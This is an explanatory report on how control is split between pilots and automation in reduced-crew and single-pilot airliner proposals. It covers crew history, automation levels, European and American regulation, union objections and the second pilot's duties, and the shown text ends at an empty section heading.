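# Dividing control between pilots and automation in cockpits with smaller crews

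## What does it mean to divide control between a pilot and a machine?

Two pilots, a captain and a first officer, fly a modern airliner. They share the work with computers that can hold a course, follow a route across an ocean and land at suitably equipped airports. Reduced-crew operations means flying with fewer pilots in the cockpit than the aircraft or the rules now require. Manufacturers and some airlines want it chiefly because crews are expensive, and some armed forces are also considering it. Another person or a machine has to take over the work of any pilot removed from the cockpit.

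Engineers use the term function allocation for deciding which tasks the human does and which the machine does. These tasks include moving the controls, noticing a fault, working out how it affects the fuel, choosing an airport, talking to air traffic control and catching a colleague's mistake. A machine may be good at one of them and useless at another.

### How five people became two

Long-range airliners of the 1950s had large flight crews. According to Barnhart (2009) in *Going Solo*, the Boeing Stratocruiser needed five people: a captain, first officer, flight engineer, navigator and radio operator. In *Flight deck changes over 50 years*, Frow, a retired pilot of the British airline BOAC, recalls a crew of six on the DC-7 in 1958 because it also carried a relief first officer.

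The radio operator tuned bulky equipment and sent regular position reports. As transistors replaced vacuum tubes, radios became reliable and simple enough for the pilots to operate, and the radio operator's job disappeared.

The navigator used charts, arithmetic and a sextant, sighting stars through a port in the top of the aircraft to fix its position to within about five miles, according to Slate. Radio beacons made this skill unnecessary over land, but navigators still used it over the oceans until the arrival of inertial navigation, which calculates an aircraft's position from a known starting point by measuring its accelerations. Pan Am put three inertial sets in each of its 747s, and the Pan Am Historical Foundation says they were accurate to within a few tenths of a mile after several thousand miles of flight.

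The flight engineer lasted longest. He sat sideways at a wall of gauges and monitored the engines, fuel and other systems. In the late 1970s microprocessors made it practical to automate much of this work, and Boeing designed the 757 and 767 for two pilots. The 747 lost its flight engineer between the 300 and 400 models. AirlineRatings' *How have aircraft cockpits changed over the decades?* reports that the number of dials and gauges the crew needed fell from 15 to 4 for an engine fire and from 20 to 3 for a loss of cabin pressure.

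The move to smaller crews involved a long labour dispute as well as new equipment. *Report of the President's Task Force on Aircraft Crew Complement* (McLucas, Drinkwater and Leaf, 1981) traces the dispute back to 1931, when most American passenger aircraft still had a single pilot. From 1948, any new transport with a take-off weight above 80,000 pounds had to carry a flight engineer, regardless of its cockpit design. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, dropped the weight rule in 1965 and tied crew size to workload, meaning the demand that tasks place on a pilot relative to what the pilot can handle. It certified the Boeing 737 for two pilots in 1967. United Airlines nevertheless flew its 737s with crews of three for more than a decade, after an arbitration panel sided with the pilots.

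President Reagan set up the task force to settle the matter for the next generation of jets. Its members concluded that two pilots could safely fly the DC-9-80, the newest type then in service, and that safety did not justify a third. Two-crew aircraft made 42 percent of scheduled American passenger departures in 1980, and McLucas and his colleagues found their safety record essentially indistinguishable from that of three-crew aircraft. The evidence on workload was weaker. Douglas, the manufacturer, counted the observable tasks in the new cockpit, found fewer than in the older DC-9-50, and inferred a lower workload, but conceded that its method left out mental work. Two airline pilots who flew the type told the task force that the new guidance system reduced workload but still needed monitoring.

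The reduction of cockpit crews from five to three to two does not show that they can shrink to one. In *Concept of Operations for RCO/SPO*, a design paper for NASA's research on single-pilot airliners, Matessa, Strybel and colleagues stress that the old specialists' functions remained. The two pilots took them on, with equipment that had made the work much lighter. The researchers expect the step from two pilots to one to be significantly harder than the earlier ones, and doubt that new cockpit automation alone could make it safe. One kind of instrument could largely take over the navigator's job, but a first officer does a bit of everything and also monitors the captain.

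### What the machines do and what the pilots do

The autopilot moves the control surfaces to fly the aircraft as the pilot has selected, such as holding a heading or climbing to an altitude. An autothrottle does the same for engine power. The pilot sets the values on a strip of knobs and buttons called the mode control panel, so a simple instruction from air traffic control takes a few seconds to carry out.

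The flight management system is a computer that holds the whole planned route, and the pilots program it through a keypad and screen. Once they connect it to the autopilot, the aircraft follows the route without further steering. Changing the destination means reprogramming the system, which takes longer than changing a heading on the panel and leaves more room for typing errors.

Alerting systems monitor the aircraft and its surroundings and alert the pilots by sound, light, text or a shaking control column. On most modern airliners, a central screen shows engine readings and fault messages, as part of the standard layout that the Flight Safety Foundation describes. Other warnings, such as those for approaching terrain, were added later. Xu (2022), in *User Centered Design (VII)*, writes that designers never properly merged them with the older ones, so a pilot in an emergency can face too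 many at once.

Xu writes that this equipment can fly every part of a trip except the take-off in normal conditions. It offers dozens of mode combinations and runs on fixed rules, so the pilot has to take over, often flying by hand, when something happens that the designers did not foresee. Automation has therefore reduced the physical work of flying but added the mental work of keeping track of what the machine is doing.

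The two pilots divide the remaining work. The pilot flying controls the flight path, whether by hand or through the autopilot. The pilot monitoring checks, handles the radio and assists. The captain and first officer can each take either role. In one arrangement that Matessa and colleagues describe, the pilot flying keeps the mode control panel and the throttles, while the pilot monitoring talks to controllers and types into the flight management system. The American pilots' union, ALPA, emphasises the pilot monitoring's less visible duty to watch for errors or failing judgement in the pilot flying and be ready to take over at once if that pilot is incapacitated (fully or partly unable to do the job).

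### Two civil forms, and the military case

European regulators distinguish two ways of flying an airliner with a smaller crew. In extended minimum-crew operations (eMCO), one pilot sits alone at the controls during cruise while the other rests, and both are in their seats for all other phases. In single-pilot operations (SiPO in European documents, SPO in American ones), one pilot handles the whole flight of a large aircraft that now needs two. Matessa and colleagues use "reduced crew operations" more narrowly than usual, for long flights with more than one pilot aboard, which is close to eMCO.

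Either form would have to be shown to be at least as safe as flying with two pilots, a standard called an equivalent level of safety. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) lists possible ways to compensate for the missing pilot, including help from the ground, a cockpit that demands less work and, for single-pilot flights, a means of coping if the pilot is incapacitated. Its study of the two concepts concluded that, with present cockpits, an equivalent level of safety "cannot be sufficiently demonstrated" for eMCO, the milder of the two.

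The two forms differ greatly when the pilot at the controls collapses. In the scenarios that Matessa and colleagues wrote for NASA, sensors detect that the pilot has stopped responding. On the flight with a resting colleague, the automation confirms that the aircraft is stable and sounds a horn, and the colleague returns to the cockpit and takes over. That colleague may have been asleep a minute earlier, which is a difficulty in itself. The single-pilot flight has no second pilot on board, so a qualified pilot on the ground takes command over a data link. If the link has failed too, the automation must land the aircraft by itself.

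The ground is thus a third place to put the work. Matessa and colleagues estimate that 100 airliners in the air today occupy about 210 people, counting two pilots each and one dispatcher for every 20 or so aircraft. If every first officer moved to a desk on the ground and looked after one flight, the total would stay the same. Flying with a single pilot reduces the number of people needed only if machines take over part of the first officer's work, or if one person on the ground can serve several aircraft.

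Military flying fits these categories only in part. Transport aircraft come closest. The US Air Force has had Boeing study long missions on which one pilot would stay on the flight deck during cruise while at least two others rest. Fighters have long flown with a single pilot, and the difficulty there is the work besides flying: searching with sensors, managing weapons and defences and, in newer plans, directing drones that accompany the aircraft. Air forces have often used a second person for such work. By the 1960s, according to Aero-Web's *The Navigator's Office*, navigators in fighters and fighter-bombers were also serving as electronic-warfare and reconnaissance specialists. Military and airline flying also differ in their aims. An airline captain in doubt can nearly always give up the destination for safety, whereas a military pilot may have to weigh the risk to the aircraft against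 the mission.

A single task can also be split between the pilot and the machine. *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human-machine system performance* (2014) compared manual operation of a weapons task with two degrees of automation. Under partial automation, the computer found and identified the target, and the pilot decided whether to release the weapon. Pilots tracked least accurately under manual operation, but they responded faster on a monitoring task under partial automation than under full automation. Leaving the release decision to the pilot therefore had a practical benefit as well as a moral one.

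### Authority is not responsibility

Authority is the power to carry out or stop an action, and responsibility is being answerable for the result. In a cockpit with two pilots and simple machinery, the captain usually has both, since the captain makes decisions, can enforce them and answers for them.

Responsibility for a flight can be separated from control of the aircraft, and in some places it already is. American rules make the airline's dispatcher share responsibility with the captain for the safe operation of the flight, although the dispatcher does not operate the controls. Automation can also separate the two in the cockpit. Airbus builds hard limits into its flight controls, so that in normal operation a pilot cannot bank the aircraft beyond 67 degrees, however far they move the stick. Boeing has preferred softer protection that a pilot can override in an emergency. Xu reports that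 engineers have argued over the two philosophies for years, and that both makers' accident rates are too low to settle the question. The captain is responsible for the flight in either aircraft, but an Airbus captain has no authority to exceed the bank limit in normal operation.

Matessa and colleagues leave the lone captain with the final decision and the ultimate responsibility. Xu does the same, except when the captain is incapacitated. But a captain who lacks the time to check a dozen automated functions, or the means to stop them, is responsible for them in name only. A machine cannot take over that responsibility either. If software has the authority to act and takes the wrong action, responsibility falls on the crew, the airline, the manufacturer or the regulator who approved it.

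### Levels of automation: one diversion, three ways

A machine's level of automation is how much of a task it does. The best-known scale, which the engineers Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank set out in 1978, has ten levels. At the lowest level, the human does everything. At the next, the computer offers a full set of options. At progressively higher levels, it recommends one option, carries it out if the human approves, or carries it out unless the human objects in time. At the highest level, it decides and acts without regard to the human.

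But machines often do only part of a task, and a single number doesn't show which part. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) therefore split a task into four stages in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*: gathering information, analysing it, deciding, and acting. Each stage has its own level, from fully manual to fully automatic.

In one scenario from Matessa and colleagues, bad weather closes the destination when the airliner is 200 nautical miles (370 km) away. The flight has to divert, which means finding another airport with a suitable runway and tolerable weather, getting a clearance and flying there. The examples below show how this job is divided at three levels, with one pilot on board and no help from the ground.

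| Stage | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | The pilot asks for weather and runway reports, airport by airport | Software collects the reports and reads the fuel state | Software collects the reports and reads the fuel state |
| Analysing it | The pilot works out distance, fuel and landing performance | Software discards unsuitable airports and ranks the rest | Software discards unsuitable airports and ranks the rest |
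| Deciding | The pilot chooses | Software recommends one airport; the pilot accepts it or picks another | Software chooses and informs those on board |
| Acting | The pilot types in the new route; the autopilot flies it | Software loads the route once the pilot approves; the autopilot flies it | Software loads the route, flies it and lands |

Even the low column includes plenty of automation, since the autopilot flies the new route once the pilot has entered it. The middle and high columns are identical for the first two stages and differ at the decision stage, in whether the machine must wait for human approval.

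The high column comes from the worst case that Matessa and colleagues consider, in which the captain has collapsed and the aircraft's radio link has failed. In this scenario, the software detects both problems, switches the transponder (the device that identifies the aircraft to radar) to the emergency codes, alerts the chief steward, picks the nearest suitable airport, lands the aircraft and stops it on the runway. Some of these functions, including automatic landing, are in daily use, but the paper describes no aircraft that has performed the whole sequence.

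The middle column may be a comfortable compromise on many tasks, but it depends on the pilot being able to judge the recommendation. A pilot who hasn't gathered any of the reports or done any of the calculations can easily approve whatever appears on the screen. This is a mild case of the out-of-the-loop problem, in which someone who only watches a machine work loses awareness and readiness. Matessa and colleagues therefore argue that designers should leave some tasks with the captain even where a machine could do them.

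Levels also do not identify who is responsible for the outcome, a criticism that EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles* relays from a paper by the engineer David Kaber. This matters for anyone who wants to write rules with them. The table, for example, does not show who is responsible for the diversion if the recommended runway turns out to be covered in ice. The three levels in EASA's 2020 roadmap for artificial intelligence, as Xu summarises them, are somewhat clearer about responsibility. On the first, the system assists the crew. On the second, it works alongside a crew that keeps full charge of the flight. On the third, it runs normal operations by itself under a human who supervises and keeps ultimate control.

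### When the division changes in flight

Each column so far has stood for a division that the designers choose and that stays fixed from take-off to landing. But Matessa and colleagues think it highly unlikely that one level of assistance would suit a whole flight. They expect tasks to pass between pilot and machine mostly when something has gone wrong and the pilot is already busy.

With adaptable automation, the pilot changes the division of tasks during the flight. Ordinary cockpits allow a basic form of this, since a pilot who wants to study a fuel problem can hand the steering to the autopilot. More ambitious designs would let the pilot delegate larger tasks, such as handling the radio or searching for an airport, and take them back later.

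With adaptive automation, the machine changes the division of control. Software might detect that the pilot has fallen behind, take over the checklists, and return them when the workload drops. The trigger might be an event, such as an engine failure, or a measurement of the pilot. A NASA review by Prinzel and Kaber (2006) treats the choice of trigger as a research topic of its own. An autopilot that disconnects when it reaches its limits also changes the division without the pilot asking, and at an awkward moment, so Matessa and colleagues want the automation to warn the pilot beforehand and explain what it can no longer handle.

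Suppose that during the diversion, the pilot starts comparing airports but is then caught up in a long exchange with air traffic control. An adaptable system leaves the comparison unfinished until the pilot thinks to hand it over, and deciding to delegate adds a task when the pilot already has too many. An adaptive system could take over immediately, but the pilot may then return to find that the machine has finished the comparison, perhaps using different assumptions about the fuel.

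## Who wants fewer pilots, who objects, and what do the rules allow?

Airbus and the French manufacturer Dassault applied to EASA between 2019 and 2022 for approval to fly large aircraft with one pilot at the controls during cruise, according to Travel Tomorrow. At the time, such flights looked possible by 2027 or 2028. EASA has since put the rulemaking on hold. In September 2026 the FAA ended a 40-year-old practice of letting one pilot fly certain business jets built for two.

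### What the manufacturers proposed

*Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025), from the European study, describes eMCO as the manufacturers explained it. One pilot may be alone at the controls only if the autopilot is engaged, the aircraft has no serious fault and the crew foresees no trouble with weather or airspace. Both pilots first review the state of the aircraft, the route ahead and the procedures for failures, and then one leaves to rest for two to two and a half hours. The resting pilot returns early if there is an engine failure, a security threat or a difficult decision.

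Airline pilots already spend short periods alone at the controls. European guidance allows one pilot to nap for up to 45 minutes while the other flies, and either may leave to use the toilet. Under extended minimum-crew operations (eMCO), the solo period would be a planned part of the flight and last about three times as long as a nap.

The manufacturers wanted to begin with recent long-haul aircraft such as the Airbus A350 and Boeing 787, as AVweb's *Proposal Launched For Single-Pilot Airline Ops During Cruise Flight Phase* reported in February 2023. By then, EASA had ruled out approving single-pilot operations before 2030.

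Airbus has been less consistent about that second step. According to AVweb's *ALPA President Blasts Airbus-Driven Single-Pilot Initiative*, Christian Scherer called single-pilot airliners "technologically feasible" soon after he took over the company's commercial aircraft business. He added that a company going to a one-person cockpit might as well go to an empty one. He has a point, because an airliner with one pilot must be able to land itself if that pilot collapses. But a system that takes over on a few flights a year could be good enough even if it were less dependable than one that flies every trip, so a single-pilot airliner could be ready some time before an empty cockpit.

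Airbus has built and tested parts of the necessary equipment. Its Dragonfly project tested automated diversion and landing on an A350. Dubois, in *Single-Pilot Operations Run Out Of Steam In Europe*, reports that Dragonfly and similar projects may stay at the research stage for years because regulators are not backing them. Another Airbus project, Optimate, spent three years testing AI assistance for moving aircraft around airports. *Airbus UpNext Completes Optimate Automated Ground Operations Campaign* (Comoglio, 2026) reports that it ended in October 2026 after 500 hours on the tarmac.

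The European Union has offered to fund research on cockpit technology that a single pilot can control without a human co-pilot on board. The funding call, CORDIS's *Next generation aircraft autonomy technologies for cockpit / pilot assistance applications*, covers work only up to validation in a laboratory.

### Where the savings would come from

In AirlineGeeks' *ALPA Says Single-Pilot Efforts Not Finished* (2025), Wendy Morse, first vice president of the American pilots' union ALPA, says that cost drove the whole idea of flying with fewer pilots. Single-pilot operations would save one pilot's salary on every flight, although some of that money would go to ground staff. The saving from eMCO is less obvious, since both pilots are still on board.

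eMCO would save money by removing the third pilot from long flights. European law ordinarily limits two pilots to 13 hours on duty. An airline that needs longer has to add a pilot and provide somewhere to rest, and with one extra pilot and proper bunks the limit rises to as much as 16 hours. The three then take turns, so that two are always at the controls. Under eMCO, two pilots could take turns with only one at the controls, and the airline could leave the third at home. It could do so only if the regulator let those two pilots stay on duty beyond the present limit.

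Rutten and colleagues assumed that the regulator would not change the duty limits. They reviewed an airline's costs, from fuel to insurance, and found that eMCO would leave most of them unchanged. It would add the cost of new procedures, training and equipment, including systems to detect a collapsed pilot, keep the aircraft safe in the meantime and maintain an acceptable workload for a lone pilot. They therefore expected no economic benefit unless the duty limits changed, and found no sign of plans to change them.

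This result is fairly weak because the analysis contains no sums of money and the conclusion follows almost directly from the assumption. The same project's *Final report on stakeholder engagement* (Ferraiuolo, 2025) describes eMCO as a concept that may allow longer flights with a crew of two, which is the benefit the impact analysis left out. Rutten and colleagues also say that eMCO aims to reduce the number of pilots on long-haul flights. They did establish that the manufacturers' business case needs permission both to leave a pilot alone and to keep a crew of two on duty for longer. The second permission would need its own evidence on fatigue.

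(Anyone looking up the limits should know that Rutten and colleagues place them in Regulation 1178/2011, which deals with pilot licences. They are in Regulation 965/2012, on air operations, as EASA's *European Plan for Aviation Safety (EPAS) Addendum to Volume I* (2025) correctly states.)

### Pilot supply, rest and the human bottleneck

Airbus and Dassault also argued that smaller crews would ease a shortage of pilots. With fewer pilots on each long-haul flight, the same number of pilots could cover more flights. But according to AVweb's 2023 report, the plan would also have required solo pilots to meet higher standards of experience and health. Airlines would then need fewer pilots overall but more who meet those standards, and these are the hardest to find because a new recruit can't gain the experience in a year or two.

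The argument that pilots would rest more if they could fly the cruise alone is stronger than the unions tend to acknowledge. Airbus has said that new technology would let crews "better organise their presence in the cockpit during the cruise phase", as quoted by Travel Tomorrow. If the cruise lasts 12 hours, each pilot in a crew of three gets four hours off when two must always be at the controls. Two pilots taking turns alone would get six hours each, minus the time a pilot needs to recover after waking and the time the two spend briefing each other at every change. Pilots on flights short enough to need only two would gain the most, since they now get only short naps.

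More time off does not necessarily reduce fatigue, though. A pilot may not sleep during the break, and spends the remaining hours at the controls alone. Rutten and colleagues agree that eMCO would give pilots more opportunities to rest, but say they cannot tell from their study whether pilots would be less tired.

A bolder argument is that people now slow the system down, because machines can gather and process information faster than a person can read it. That is plausible for fuel calculations or sorting through weather reports. It is much less plausible for judgement, and it leaves out the check that a second person provides. In one of the European simulator sessions, a lone pilot picked the wrong airport for a diversion, and the error went uncorrected until the second pilot came back and the two worked through the decision together.

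### Military programmes

The bottleneck argument has had more influence on military research. In 2014 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, launched a programme called ALIAS (Aircrew Labor In-Cockpit Automation System) to develop a removable kit that would add a high degree of automation to existing aircraft and let them fly with fewer crew. The kit was to handle a whole mission from take-off to landing, including system failures. The pilot would stop operating individual systems and become a mission supervisor who sets goals and leaves the details to the software.

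Contractors tried different ways of doing this. Aurora Flight Sciences put a robotic arm in the co-pilot's seat to work the ordinary controls, and in 2017 the arm landed a simulated Boeing 737. Sikorsky connected its software directly to the flight controls. In February 2022, a Black Hawk helicopter with Sikorsky's system flew for about half an hour over Fort Campbell, Kentucky, with nobody on board.

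The Black Hawk flight was a technical achievement. It showed that the software can fly an empty helicopter on a planned route, but it did not test the role DARPA had in mind for the pilot. With no one in the cockpit, the flight could not show whether a supervisor would understand what the software was doing or notice in time that it was pursuing the wrong goal.

The US Air Force has also tried flying with a smaller crew and no new equipment. In October 2022, a wing at McConnell Air Force Base in Kansas flew a KC-46, a tanker based on the Boeing 767, with one pilot and one boom operator, who controls the refuelling pipe. An instructor pilot was also on board as a safety observer. The Air Force presented the trial as preparation for a major war, in which a base under threat might have to launch its tankers with whoever was available.

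Airlines cannot use that reasoning, because a military commander may accept a higher risk of losing an aircraft when leaving it on the ground is more dangerous, and air forces approve their own crews and procedures. The tanker trial is evidence that a skilled pilot can complete a prepared mission alone with help from another crew member. Because the trial had few flights and a safety pilot on board, it could not show how often such missions would go wrong. The long transport missions that Boeing studied for the Air Force are closer to eMCO, though they have more pilots on board.

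### The unions' objections

ALPA's president, Jason Ambrosi, has called eMCO "a gamble with safety". Walsh reports in *Associations Urge Airbus to Reconsider Single Pilot Cockpit Proposal* that Ambrosi wrote to Airbus chief executive Guillaume Faury to urge him to reconsider. The pilots' associations argue that technology should support two pilots, not replace either of them. ALPA runs a campaign called "Safety Starts With 2".

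Ambrosi also warned his audience that foreign regulators might make things easy for their own manufacturers and then force the American side to follow. EASA has hardly behaved that way since, but the underlying concern is reasonable, because if one large market approved smaller crews, airlines elsewhere would face competitors with lower costs.

The European Cockpit Association (ECA) and the International Federation of Air Line Pilots' Associations (IFALPA) took part in consultations for the European study, as did Airbus, Dassault, Embraer, the airlines' association IATA, the FAA and ICAO, the United Nations agency for civil aviation. Ferraiuolo records that the subject proved "very sensitive". In September 2023 EASA asked the researchers to stop updating and promoting their website. They also never opened a LinkedIn account, at EASA's request, and stayed away from outside conferences. The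 International Transport Workers' Federation (ITF) has sided with the pilots.

When the study came out in June 2025, the unions treated it as a victory. Aviationline's *Single-pilot concept stalls on safety grounds for now* attributes to IFALPA a statement that science now supports the pilots' concerns, though this is "not a final verdict". The caveat is more accurate than the claim of support, since Rutten and colleagues had not seen all of the technology that the manufacturers intended to use. They write repeatedly that they could not estimate how well the support systems would work, because the manufacturers had provided no details. They found several functions of the second pilot that present equipment does not replace, but they did not and could not measure an accident rate for eMCO. Still, the manufacturers were asking for the change, and withholding the details did not help their case.

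Both sides have a financial interest. Manufacturers could sell aircraft that are cheaper to operate, airlines could employ fewer pilots, and the unions represent the pilots whose jobs would be cut. Pilots were also wrong about crew size in the dispute over a third crew member in the Boeing 737. That history and the manufacturers' financial motive are reasons to ask both sides for evidence. The independent researchers reached conclusions closer to the unions' position on whether today's cockpit makes up for an absent pilot.

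Morse describes the present situation as a pause and not an end, and ALPA has kept up its campaign.

### The legal position

EU Regulation 965/2012 requires two pilots at the controls for commercial flights in any jet and in any aircraft with more than nine passenger seats. EASA notes that a single pilot may fly commercially at night or on instruments only in a turboprop with nine seats or fewer. In the United States, section 121.385 of the federal aviation regulations requires at least two pilots for the airlines it covers, including all the major passenger carriers.

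Regulators also approve a minimum crew for each new aircraft type when they certify it, and flying with fewer people is illegal unless the regulator grants an exemption. Airbus would therefore need both a change in the operating rules and approval for a cockpit that one pilot can manage. According to AVweb's 2023 report, eMCO would also need ICAO's approval. European permission alone would be of limited use, since most of the long routes where eMCO could save money lead into other countries' airspace.

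Any change has to provide an equivalent level of safety, which is very hard to show with accident statistics. If two-pilot airliners have one fatal accident in every five million flights, an airline would need about 15 million flights in a row without a fatal accident to show with 95 percent confidence that a new way of flying is no worse. No trial could be that large, and no regulator would permit one without some other reason to think the flights were safe.

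Rutten and colleagues instead compared the two ways of flying scenario by scenario. They first described how a normal crew coordinates the flight, controls the aircraft, manages its path and deals with emergencies. For each scenario, they then asked what would change if one pilot were resting. When an engine fails, for example, a lone pilot has to work out which engine it is and carry out the right procedure with no colleague to check either step. They concluded that equivalent safety would require some system or procedure to do that checking. This method can find a gap but cannot estimate how many accidents it would cause. It is also hard to use for weighing trade-offs, such as whether a better-rested crew at landing might make up for a weaker one in cruise.

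### Europe: prove the cockpit first

EASA had begun to back away from reduced crews before the study was finished. In January 2025 it postponed its decision on them from 2027 to 2030, according to *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030* (Goytia, 2025). It also changed the purpose of rulemaking task RMT.0739, which had been to produce a framework for the safe introduction of eMCO. The task would instead address "smart cockpits", which are flight decks that reduce the crew's workload, monitor the pilots' performance and alertness, and detect incapacitation.

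Under the new policy, manufacturers must first show that this technology makes ordinary two-pilot flying safer. EASA would consider new ways of operating only after that, based on data from those flights. In the meantime, manufacturers can sell the equipment as a safety improvement, and an airline that buys it takes no risk with its crews.

Two-pilot flights can answer some of the open questions well. If a monitoring system signals that one pilot is unwell, the other can see at once whether that is true, so every false alarm is recorded. Software that checks a pilot's entries can likewise be compared with the other pilot's checks. But these flights will always have a second pilot to catch what the equipment misses, and they cannot show how someone behaves after two hours alone. EASA would eventually need simulator trials of solo flying with the new equipment, or a carefully limited trial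 in real aircraft.

EASA's *European Plan for Aviation Safety (EPAS)* (2026) lists the smart-cockpit task among nine actions on hold and the research project on reduced crews as completed. Europe therefore has no active rulemaking on eMCO, and none under that task on the technology that is supposed to come first. In November 2025, EASA said it expected to have a fully revised safety plan towards the end of 2026, to apply from 2027.

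EASA has continued to work on artificial intelligence. In November 2025 it published a first proposal for AI rules in aviation, and public comments closed in March 2026. The proposal would set general standards for technical assurance, human factors and ethics in systems that assist people or work with them. EASA plans to finalize the general standards in 2027 and is separately adapting the rules for particular fields, such as air operations.

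In June 2026 EASA went further in a concept paper, which is guidance, not law. According to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026), the concept paper covers "advanced automation", including operations where the human user is remote or absent. EASA is therefore considering how to approve machines that might need nobody in the cockpit, even though it has stopped work on removing one pilot during cruise. These positions don't necessarily conflict, because the AI guidance covers all of aviation, including drones and air traffic control, and sets no crew numbers.

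The cockpit AI on show at EASA's conference in September was much more modest. FOR-DEC AI, from the company Kairós Aeroespacial, was one of ten finalists in a competition there. It is named after a method crews use to make decisions: facts, options, risks and benefits, decision, execution, check. The software arranges the information, compares the options and points out what is uncertain. Kairós says that the pilot still decides and that the crew can trace the software's reasoning. A tool like this fits EASA's policy because two pilots could use it now. It would also be valuable to a pilot flying alone, who has no colleague to discuss the options with.

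### The Citation decision in the United States

The United States has run something like a long experiment in removing the second pilot from small private jets. Cessna's Citation 500 series includes versions that look much alike but are certified under different rules. Some, approved under the rules for small aircraft (Part 23), may fly with one pilot if they have certain equipment. Others are heavier than 12,500 pounds, come under the same rules as airliners (Part 25), and need two pilots.

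In 1984 the FAA granted Cessna an exemption that let one pilot fly the two-pilot versions of its aircraft. According to FAA's *Notice of Policy Change and Rescission of Single-Pilot Training Exemptions* (2026), the agency wanted to give operators more flexibility and lower costs, and to collect data that would help it decide whether to change the general rules. Some commenters worried about safety, but the FAA answered that no data showed single-pilot flying in the lighter versions to be less safe than two-pilot flying in the heavier ones. It later gave exemptions to training companies, which let them train and test pilots and sign their logbooks to authorize them to fly alone.

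The FAA ended the single-pilot exemption for the Cessna Citation 500 in late September 2026. About 1,250 aircraft are affected, according to *FAA Rescinds Single-Pilot Exemption for Cessna Citation 500* (Comoglio, 2026). The agency said that the training companies had broken the exemption's conditions, the accident record was poor, and the system was badly designed for oversight.

The first is the best documented. A review that began in 2024 found incomplete records, flight training on devices that the exemption did not allow, and improper tests, some with falsified paperwork. Of 14 exemption holders in one category of training company, 13 lost their exemption or failed to get it extended. The FAA also mentions a May 2025 crash that killed all six people on board. The pilot had received an improper test six months earlier. Investigators have not yet determined the cause of that crash, or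 of a December 2025 accident in which the pilot flew without a qualified second pilot.

The FAA found that, over 18 years, two-pilot Citations flown by one person had about twice the accident rate of Citations approved for one pilot. But it calculated the rate per aircraft, not per hour flown. The difference would vanish if the heavier two-pilot jets flew twice as many hours a year as the others, and would grow if they flew fewer. Ryan (2026) reports in *Bedford Open to New Citation Single-Pilot Path* that the National Business Aviation Association (NBAA) and the Citation Jet Pilots Association dispute the data.

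The FAA's accounts of what it compared also differ. AIN's *Bedford Agrees To Continue Cessna Citation Single-pilot Discussion* (2026) reports that the agency's administrator, Bryan Bedford, told an NBAA convention in October that the record of single-pilot flights under the exemption was more than twice as bad as that of two-pilot flights. But the published notice compares two single-pilot groups, so its figures cannot show how much safety a second pilot adds. At most, they suggest that one pilot does worse in a cockpit approved for two than in a cockpit approved for one, which would support EASA's view that the cockpit has to change before the crew does. Even that is uncertain, because the groups may also have differed in aircraft age and the quality of pilot training.

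Airlines can learn more from the oversight problem. A training company signed a pilot's logbook and then had no further role in how that pilot flew. If the company lost its exemption, the pilot might not find out and might keep flying alone illegally. The FAA contrasts this with exemptions for airlines, which remain responsible for their pilots from one flight to the next. An airline flying eMCO would be easier to supervise than hundreds of private owners, but its safety would still depend, as the Citations' did, on someone continuing to enforce the right training, honest tests and working equipment long after the approval.

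The burden of proof has also shifted. In 1984 the FAA was satisfied because no data showed any harm. Bedford now says the FAA should not consider an exemption without an alternative that is at least as safe. EASA applied the same standard to eMCO in 2025.

The owners' groups have asked for a 90-day pause and a joint working group, *Pilot Groups Seek 90-Day Pause on Citation Exemptions* reports (Ryan, 2026). They complain that the FAA has punished operators who followed the rules along with those who did not. They would like extra training combined with a supplemental type certificate, a formal approval for a modified aircraft and a route that some other countries have used. Bedford called the idea interesting. This approach would tie permission to fly alone to the equipment in a particular cockpit, whereas the old exemption tied it mainly to a signature in the pilot's logbook.

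## What does the second pilot do that would have to be replaced?

If permission to fly alone depends on the cockpit's equipment, as the Citation owners suggest, someone has to decide what that equipment must do. The second pilot shares the work, checks the other pilot's actions and decisions, notices when that pilot falls ill or falls asleep, takes over if necessary, and makes it harder for one person to crash the aircraft on purpose. Engineers and researchers have considered three main substitutes: more automation on board, a pilot on the ground, and the cabin crew.

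| The second pilot's job | Onboard automation | Pilot on the ground | Cabin crew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing the work | Can do many routine tasks | Can handle the radio, route entries and checklists | Very little |
| Checking actions and decisions | Can check predictable entries, but few judgements | Can check whatever the data link transmits | Cannot do it |
| Noticing illness or sleep | Detects some total collapses, but partial ones poorly | Can question the pilot or watch a video feed | Finds a total collapse at the next visit |
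| Taking over | Can hold a steady course; some systems can land | Can command the autopilot while the link works | Only with a trained back-up pilot on board |
| Guarding against deliberate harm | Cannot easily tell a harmful command from a normal one | May notice, but needs the power to intervene | May deter the pilot or open the door |

### Taxiing in fog

Huddlestone, Sears and Harris (2017), in *The use of operational event sequence diagrams and work domain analysis techniques*, studied taxiing from the runway to the gate in poor visibility. They used operating manuals and interviews with test pilots and airline captains to chart the tasks in order, with a column for each person and piece of equipment. They then looked for ways to reassign every task in the second pilot's column.

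The pilot flying steers, brakes and looks outside. The second pilot writes down the controller's route and traces it on the airport chart with a finger while the pilot flying confirms it. As the aircraft moves, the second pilot compares its heading and speed with the chart. The second pilot also works through the after-landing checklist, which includes switching off the weather radar to protect ground staff from its emissions.

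The second pilot also watches the right side of the aircraft. A captain in the left seat cannot see the right wingtip, or an aircraft approaching from the right once a turn has begun. In an Airbus A320, the pilots sit five metres ahead of the nose wheel, so they have to pass the start of a turn before steering into it.

Most of the second pilot's functions in this scenario were checking, surveillance and monitoring. This is a good reason to distrust workload studies that count visible actions, such as Douglas's study of the DC-9-80, because they record little of the work of a pilot who spends five minutes confirming that the aircraft is on the right taxiway.

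Huddlestone and colleagues propose a satellite-navigation display for the taxi route, with a copy for a pilot on the ground to check. Infrared cameras and proximity sensors, like a car's parking sensors, would help with the lookout. The captain would complete the essential part of the checklist before taxiing and the rest at the gate, which takes some extra time but requires no new equipment.

These ideas are sensible, but the study tested them only on paper. The new arrangement makes the captain responsible for the whole lookout, with more displays to help. The researchers concede that their charts show which tasks a person is doing but not how much mental effort the tasks take, which would be the most useful thing to know about a captain alone in fog.

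### Checking another person's work

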